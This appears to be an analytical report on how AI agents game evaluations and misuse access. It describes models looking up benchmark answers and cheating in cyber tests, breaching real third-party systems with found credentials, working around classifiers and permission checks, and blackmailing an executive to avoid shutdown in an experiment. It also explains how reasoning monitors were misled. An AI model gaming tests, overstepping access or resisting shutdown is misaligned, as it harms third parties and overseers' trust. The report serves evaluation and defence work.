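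Simply telling the model that a situation is real does not help. That statement reduced compliance with harmful requests by nearly six percentage points, more than the warning about a grader did. An evaluator who adds it may therefore be measuring how the model responds to the reassurance.

Anthropic has tried a different approach, which doesn't depend on making a test look real. With Claude Opus 4.6, it inhibited the internal representations linked to being tested and repeated its behavioural audits, along with tests of deception and sycophancy. This lets an evaluator keep the same scenario and change only how the model represents it. But the method works only if the evaluator has found the right representations, and the empty answers in Heidari and colleagues' experiment show that altering a model's activations too strongly can spoil the test.

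The 25 specialists UK AISI interviewed for its May report disagreed about whether evidence from honeypots is meaningful. The evidence is most doubtful when a model that suspects a test behaves well, because it might behave differently if it thought the situation was real. Suspicion is a much weaker excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation, because Mythos 5 gave that explanation when its targets were real.

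## Identifying a specific test and looking for its answers

A model that recognises a test may also work out which one it is. If the test is public, its answers may be online, and a model with web access can look for them. In March 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had done both in two runs of BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions that measures how well a model can find obscure facts on the web.

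### Two runs of BrowseComp

In both runs, several copies of Opus worked as a team and began with ordinary research. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, in one case they processed about 30 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from dozens of sites in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, Opus began to examine the question itself. It was so specific that Opus suspected someone had invented it for an exam or benchmark. Opus also considered that the question might be an unanswerable one meant to test whether an AI would admit defeat.

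The model first guessed that the benchmark was GAIA, then ruled that out, identified BrowseComp and obtained the answers. In one run it then checked the answer with an ordinary web search, and in the other it submitted the answer directly.

This took a lot of computation. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (ypyl, 2026) reports that one run used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. Opus tried the same strategy on 16 other questions and failed. On four of those, it abandoned the research entirely to search for the benchmark and gave no usable answer. In total, it tried the strategy on only 18 of 1,266 questions, or 1.4%, although all of them came from the same test. Repeated failure probably contributed as much to its suspicion as the wording of the questions.

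In nine further cases, Opus came across answers that had leaked onto the web. Together with the two deliberate cases, these make up the 11 questions (0.87%) that Anthropic's check flagged when Opus worked as a team. Opus worked out the test and obtained its answers only in the two deliberate cases, or 0.16% of questions. When Opus worked as a single agent, the check flagged three questions (0.24%). The higher rate for teams could be due to chance. If both set-ups had the same underlying rate, a split at least as uneven as 11 to three would still occur about 6% of the time.

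The effect on the score was small. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again, Opus still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to 85.9%.

### How much Opus had to infer

Anthropic did not treat the episode as a security problem, because nobody had told Opus to limit its search. But the company said the episode raised concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task. It warned that when models have web access, careful design alone cannot guarantee a test's integrity, and evaluators should expect models to keep finding ways around their precautions.

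flyingpenguin's blog post *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock* calls Anthropic's account "disinformation". OpenAI had scrambled the answers to keep search engines from indexing them, but the scrambled answers and the key were both public, so Opus had no real encryption to break. The post adds that login requirements, a genuine access control, stopped six of the attempts.

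The critic is right about the answers, which were almost directly exposed to Opus. Opus did have to infer that it was taking BrowseComp, but this was unusually easy to check, because finding its own question in a published test would immediately confirm the guess. The case is therefore better evidence of persistence than of an ability to infer secrets.

The 18 attempts may also be less of a repeated pattern than they look. According to *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on LessWrong, some commercial websites automatically turn search queries into lasting public pages. Agents that take a test online can therefore leak the test by leaving fragments of their searches where later agents may find them. If that happened here, the attempts were not fully independent.

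### Answers that agents come across

An agent can also find a test's answers without suspecting that it is being tested. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents that answer questions through many rounds of web search do this. They used six sets of medical and scientific questions, several from exams that study websites copy widely. They mainly tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research because they could read every step of its searches.

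The table shows how often Tongyi opened a page that contained the answer to its question, and how much web search improved its score.

| Question set | Questions with the answer found | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
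| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Leaked answers could account for all of the improvement on the first four sets, but very little of it on the two hardest. Searching raised Tongyi's score on MedXpertQA by 12 percentage points, but turned up leaked answers to fewer than 1% of the questions. The automatic detector missed some leaks (it found 83% of those that people identified in Medbullets), but far too few to change this conclusion.

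The paper's headline result, that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, is doubtful. That figure matches the difference on Humanity's Last Exam between the score on all questions and the score on those where no search result pointed to a site likely to host test material. But Tongyi found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could raise its score by two percentage points at most.

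Opening a page with the answer on it does not always change the result. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it almost certainly did not need most of those pages.

Coding tests have a similar weakness, because many ask a model to repeat a change that programmers have already made to public software. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.8 found the published change and submitted it instead of writing its own. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own records in 2025 and found two such cases in 498 tasks for OpenAI's o3. It also found four cases in which o3 or GPT-5 solved a hacking puzzle with a solution from the web. Successful shortcuts were rare on most of its tests,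 but attempts were much more common.

### The British review of cyber tests

In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported how often models attempted shortcuts in the institute's cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to hack into a simulated system, within set rules, to find a hidden string of characters. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the institute counted any action outside the task's scope or against its rules as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

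All five models tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475). Some models searched the internet for solutions, some probed the evaluation software for the answer, and some attacked systems outside the task. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, so the institute thinks training details matter more than a model's raw ability.

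These models could look for the answer without inferring that they were in a safety evaluation. A task that asks for a hidden string is plainly a puzzle, and someone who wants to solve a puzzle may look up the solution. The rates are therefore evidence of what models do when an answer seems available, not of how well they recognise tests.

When researchers asked the models about their conduct, the models called it wrong less than half the time. They often admitted what they had done but said it was allowed. The institute accepts that some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding, which unclear rules can cause. CAISI found that its own instructions for the hacking puzzles had never told models not to look up solutions online.

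The models' written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. It gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning about the action in 87% of cases, because that model decides when to write reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

The institute says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has got away with cheating in them. This is useful evidence, because people looked for cheating and corrected for what they found. But the review can't rule out a shortcut that every reviewer mistook for a legitimate solution. In a hypothetical case where models had succeeded with 40 shortcuts and reviewers had caught 95% of them, two would remain in the results, and the institute could still truthfully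 say it knew of none.

The automated monitor that produced the cheating rates has a similar limit. The institute estimated how much cheating the monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already identified, so the estimate is a poor guide to the kinds of cheating that people tend to overlook. The institute treats the rates as lower bounds.

The attempted supply-chain attack by Claude Mythos 5 was part of a series of actions between 25 and 28 July that showed misconduct could go unnoticed for a while. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute's security team discovered the actions through unusual network traffic, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation. The institute is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, though the incident doesn't show that any published score is wrong.

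### Public and private tests

Identifying a public test tells a model what to search for. If the evaluators have never published the questions or answers, the model has nothing to look up, although it may still infer what they hope to see. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, keeps some of its reasoning puzzles private and used them to score Opus 4.6, which got 94.0% on the first version of the test and 69.2% on the second. Anthropic had trained the model on the first version's public puzzles, so a score on those would have been much harder to interpret.

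Test questions are hard to keep private while they are in use. An evaluator who tests a model hosted by its developer has to send the questions to the developer's servers, and an agent with web access may type them into a search engine.

Keeping the questions off the web also doesn't help if the answer is inside the test environment. CAISI found that agents had discovered the solution to one hacking puzzle in a configuration file included by accident. In another CAISI test, which included private tasks, models passed some tasks without exploiting the intended software flaw, because the scoring program checked only the effect.

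Such shortcuts can affect results far more than the leaks in BrowseComp did. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had obtained information about hidden tests in one task and hidden source code describing the expected answer in another. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

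### Blocklists and offline testing

A blocklist stops an agent from opening particular websites or pages. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, Anthropic used a blocklist with 27 entries, ranging from a major dataset host to a single forum thread. It also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review every transcript for leaked answers, and people checked the ones Sonnet flagged. A better check later found three cases that these precautions had missed, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%.

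Blocking a list of individual pages stops only the leaks that somebody has already found. Blocking whole sites catches more, but it also removes pages that an agent could legitimately use. Web addresses are also a poor measure of harm. Wang and colleagues found that, on two of the six question sets, Tongyi did worse on questions whose search results included a suspicious address. Many of those pages contained no answer, while forums and study sites that were not on any list might contain one.

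Cutting off the internet removes this problem entirely for tests that don't need it. CAISI announced in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) that it would run its coding tests fully offline and limit internet access in its cybersecurity tests to software installation and a list of approved sites. Agents had most often gone online to install software, so these limits should hinder them little. Stricter limits could make a model look less capable than it would be in real work, where it can consult documentation.

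BrowseComp requires something to search. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, but they did not test this defence. One of their results suggests the choice of documents would matter. The agent Valyu, which seems to search selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, but it found them 78% of the time on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

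UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* points out that the emptiness of a closed environment may also lead an agent to infer that it is being tested. An evaluator may therefore be unable to hide both the answers and the test itself.

Isolating a test protects its answers only if models can't get around the isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep a cybersecurity test offline, and some copied private test data from another company's systems into a public dataset. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this did not improve their scores. Agents had read a public description of how the test was scored, but OpenAI's internal version used different scoring.

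## Credentials and plans left within an agent's reach

An agent that searches for a test's answers may come across other secrets. Passwords and access keys are often in the same folders and logs as the material it needs for its work, and plans are in the mailboxes and shared documents that people ask it to summarise. Because the agent can read these secrets directly, the risk depends on what it can open and what it does with what it finds.

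### Credentials outside a weakened sandbox

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agents can reach. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

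The fall from 39% to about 3% is good evidence that newer models are less inclined to cross a boundary they could cross. A model that never found the gap would also score well, but this is unlikely to explain the improvement because the newer models are generally more capable. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, since it would amount to two cases in 1,000 scenarios.

The test measures what a model does with an opportunity, not how often real workplaces provide one. It counts credentials and files together, so the rate for passwords alone could be quite different. It also counts only use, so a model that read a key but didn't use it might not appear in the figures. Kovacs (2026) uses the word "escapes" in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, but getting past a barrier that testers have weakened is much easier than breaking out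 of a sound one.

Some of the improvement may also come from models recognising that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In the behavioural audit that cheema discusses, suspicion shaped Opus 5.5's choices less often than Mythos 5.2's, yet the two models had almost the same rate in the sandbox. This is evidence that suspicion does not explain the low rates, but it is weak because the audit and the sandbox were different tests.

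A rate of 3.1% is also less reassuring for an agent that meets many such opportunities. If each were independent, an agent that met 100 of them would have about a 96% chance of using something from outside its sandbox at least once. The opportunities are probably not independent, because a model may do this every time in a few kinds of situation and never in the rest.

Similar behaviour has appeared without a deliberately weakened sandbox. Anthropic reports that an external tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated the incident as low severity. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs.

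### The July 2026 review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which AI models did obtain other people's credentials. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Like the British institute's cyber tests, these exercises ask models to find hidden data.

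The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction because the models had used a connection that was already open and had not "escaped" their test environment.

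The organisations' security was also weak in places. Claude needed only basic techniques, and some of the passwords it encountered were easy to guess. One company had left credentials readable on a page exposed to the internet.

The table gives the consequences, including details that Anthropic added in a longer assessment in September.

| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
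|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and user data from one organisation and deleted records | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model (one run) | Broke into one company's online application | Eventually stopped |

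The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before the review. Anthropic had managed to reach two organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

The stolen credentials belonged to third parties, and the tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data. The incidents show that a model pursuing a task may take credentials it comes across and use them to get further, but they don't show a model obtaining an overseer's password. An evaluator who leaves her own key where an agent can read it is relying on the agent not to take and use it.

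The six runs were about 0.004% of those reviewed, but most runs presumably offered no real credentials to take, so this figure doesn't measure how often models take credentials they can reach. The first search also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity.

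### What the models knew about their targets

Anthropic's first explanation, in July, was that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had believed its targets were simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that the research model stopped when it realised its target was real.

By September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real led the model to acknowledge possible harm more often, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. When they restarted the research model, it usually continued its attack, so its earlier decision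 to stop may have been luck.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model became much less likely to continue when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearly stating which systems and credentials are off limits may therefore help with some models, but it is weak protection against a model that discounts evidence that conflicts with its goal.

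This can also happen without a misconfigured connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns the British institute's own test, in which Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

### A planned replacement in the mailbox

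The best-known evidence about plans comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 on agentic misalignment, its term for harmful behaviour that a model chooses in pursuit of its goals. The researchers gave models access to the email of a fictional company, where the model worked as an assistant. Some messages revealed that an executive intended to shut the assistant down that afternoon and replace it. Others revealed that the same executive was having an affair.

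Models from several developers often threatened to expose the executive's affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version of the experiment. To make the threat, a model had to understand that it was the system due to be shut down, and that the messages about the shutdown and the affair concerned the same man. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model with access to a mailbox can discover a plan to replace it and connect that plan with other messages.

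That is a fairly modest inference, because the model could read the plan directly and only had to link it to another fact in the same mailbox. Working out an unstated plan from scattered meetings and changes of routine would be much harder, and the experiment did not test that.

Critics called the set-up contrived because the researchers had closed off most other ways for the model to prevent its replacement and had put the important messages close together in a small collection. Anthropic acknowledged both limitations and said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. The lack of alternatives affects how often a model would resort to blackmail, but not whether it can understand its email. The small collection is a stronger objection to conclusions about what a model could infer, because a real mailbox may contain thousands of messages, and colleagues who already know about a plan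 seldom spell it out to one another.

A search tool would remove some of that difficulty. An assistant asked to summarize next quarter's projects might retrieve every message about its own replacement without being curious about its future or breaking any rule.

A model that reads a plan normally loses it when the conversation ends, unless the software saves a memory, the model writes a note that it can open later, or the developer uses the text in training. So if one copy of a model reads a plan on Monday, another copy being tested on Tuesday won't necessarily know about it. But an agent with lasting access to the mailbox doesn't need a memory, because it can find the message again.

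### Defences with test results behind them

After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught them. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught them. The classifiers that restrict hacking in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents in the July review. A different set of classifiers, which blocks dangerous actions when Claude Code works with less supervision, would have blocked two.

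Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they wrongly concluded from the reasoning that the targets were simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's own account of its situation can therefore repeat the agent's mistake.

These results are useful but probably too optimistic, because the incidents were already known when Anthropic ran the tests. They also concern attacks on other people's systems, which are fairly conspicuous. A hacking classifier would not flag an agent that opens a settings file it is allowed to read and sees a password there.

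Changes in training also seem to have helped. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The much lower rates in the weakened sandbox also suggest progress, but even a 3% rate is too high to justify leaving a valuable credential within reach.

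Anthropic believes that isolating the tests from the internet, as intended, would have prevented its incidents. This follows almost directly from the fact that every target was online. The company stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of internet access. It has since hardened its test environments, and outside partners must meet new requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic has not measured how much these requirements reduce the risk.

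### Defences that rest on general practice

The usual advice on credentials is older than AI agents. NIST's guidance on "zero trust" networks, which treat no user or device as safe merely because it is inside the organisation, recommends granting access one session at a time, with only the privileges the task needs. The reasoning applies to agents, but none of the tests described above measured how much giving credentials a shorter lifetime or narrower scope reduces the harm agents can do.

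A key that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in a log the next day, but the time limit offers less protection if the agent finds the key at once. The malicious software in the Mythos 5 incident was available for only about an hour, which was long enough for a security company to lose its credentials. Limiting what a key can access helps however quickly the agent acts, since a key that can only read one folder will not give access to the test server.

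The case for keeping secrets out of files and prompts is stronger, because the sandbox tests and the incidents both show that models sometimes use the secrets they find. But moving a password from a file into a running program may not be enough, as Mythos Preview's behaviour showed. A safer arrangement, already common in software, is for a separate service to log in on the agent's behalf without showing it the password. The connection's permissions still need limits, because an agent can misuse the connection without seeing the password.

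An agent that runs under an evaluator's account can usually open everything she can. A separate account lets her employer give the agent less access, and makes it easier to tell from the logs whether she or the agent opened a file. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the cybersecurity firm NyxLab, told PBS that, in Gan's opinion, security increasingly depends on controlling what agents are authorized to do and which of their actions require approval.

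Approval also works only if the agent cannot get around it. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases where the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean nearly 100 cases per million. Limits enforced by the server that holds the files are harder to evade than checks in the agent's own software.

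Keeping test plans out of shared workspaces has the least direct evidence behind it. Nobody seems to have compared how models behave in a test when they can open the plan and when they can't. The argument for separation rests on the mailbox experiment and on cases such as the puzzle whose solution CAISI had accidentally left in a configuration file. Separation would also have meant more work for the staff who used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluations, because they would have had to do more of the debugging themselves. They could have kept the reasons for a test, and the decision that depended on it, in documents the model could not open, but an assistant can hardly repair scoring code without reading it, and the code shows what the test rewards.
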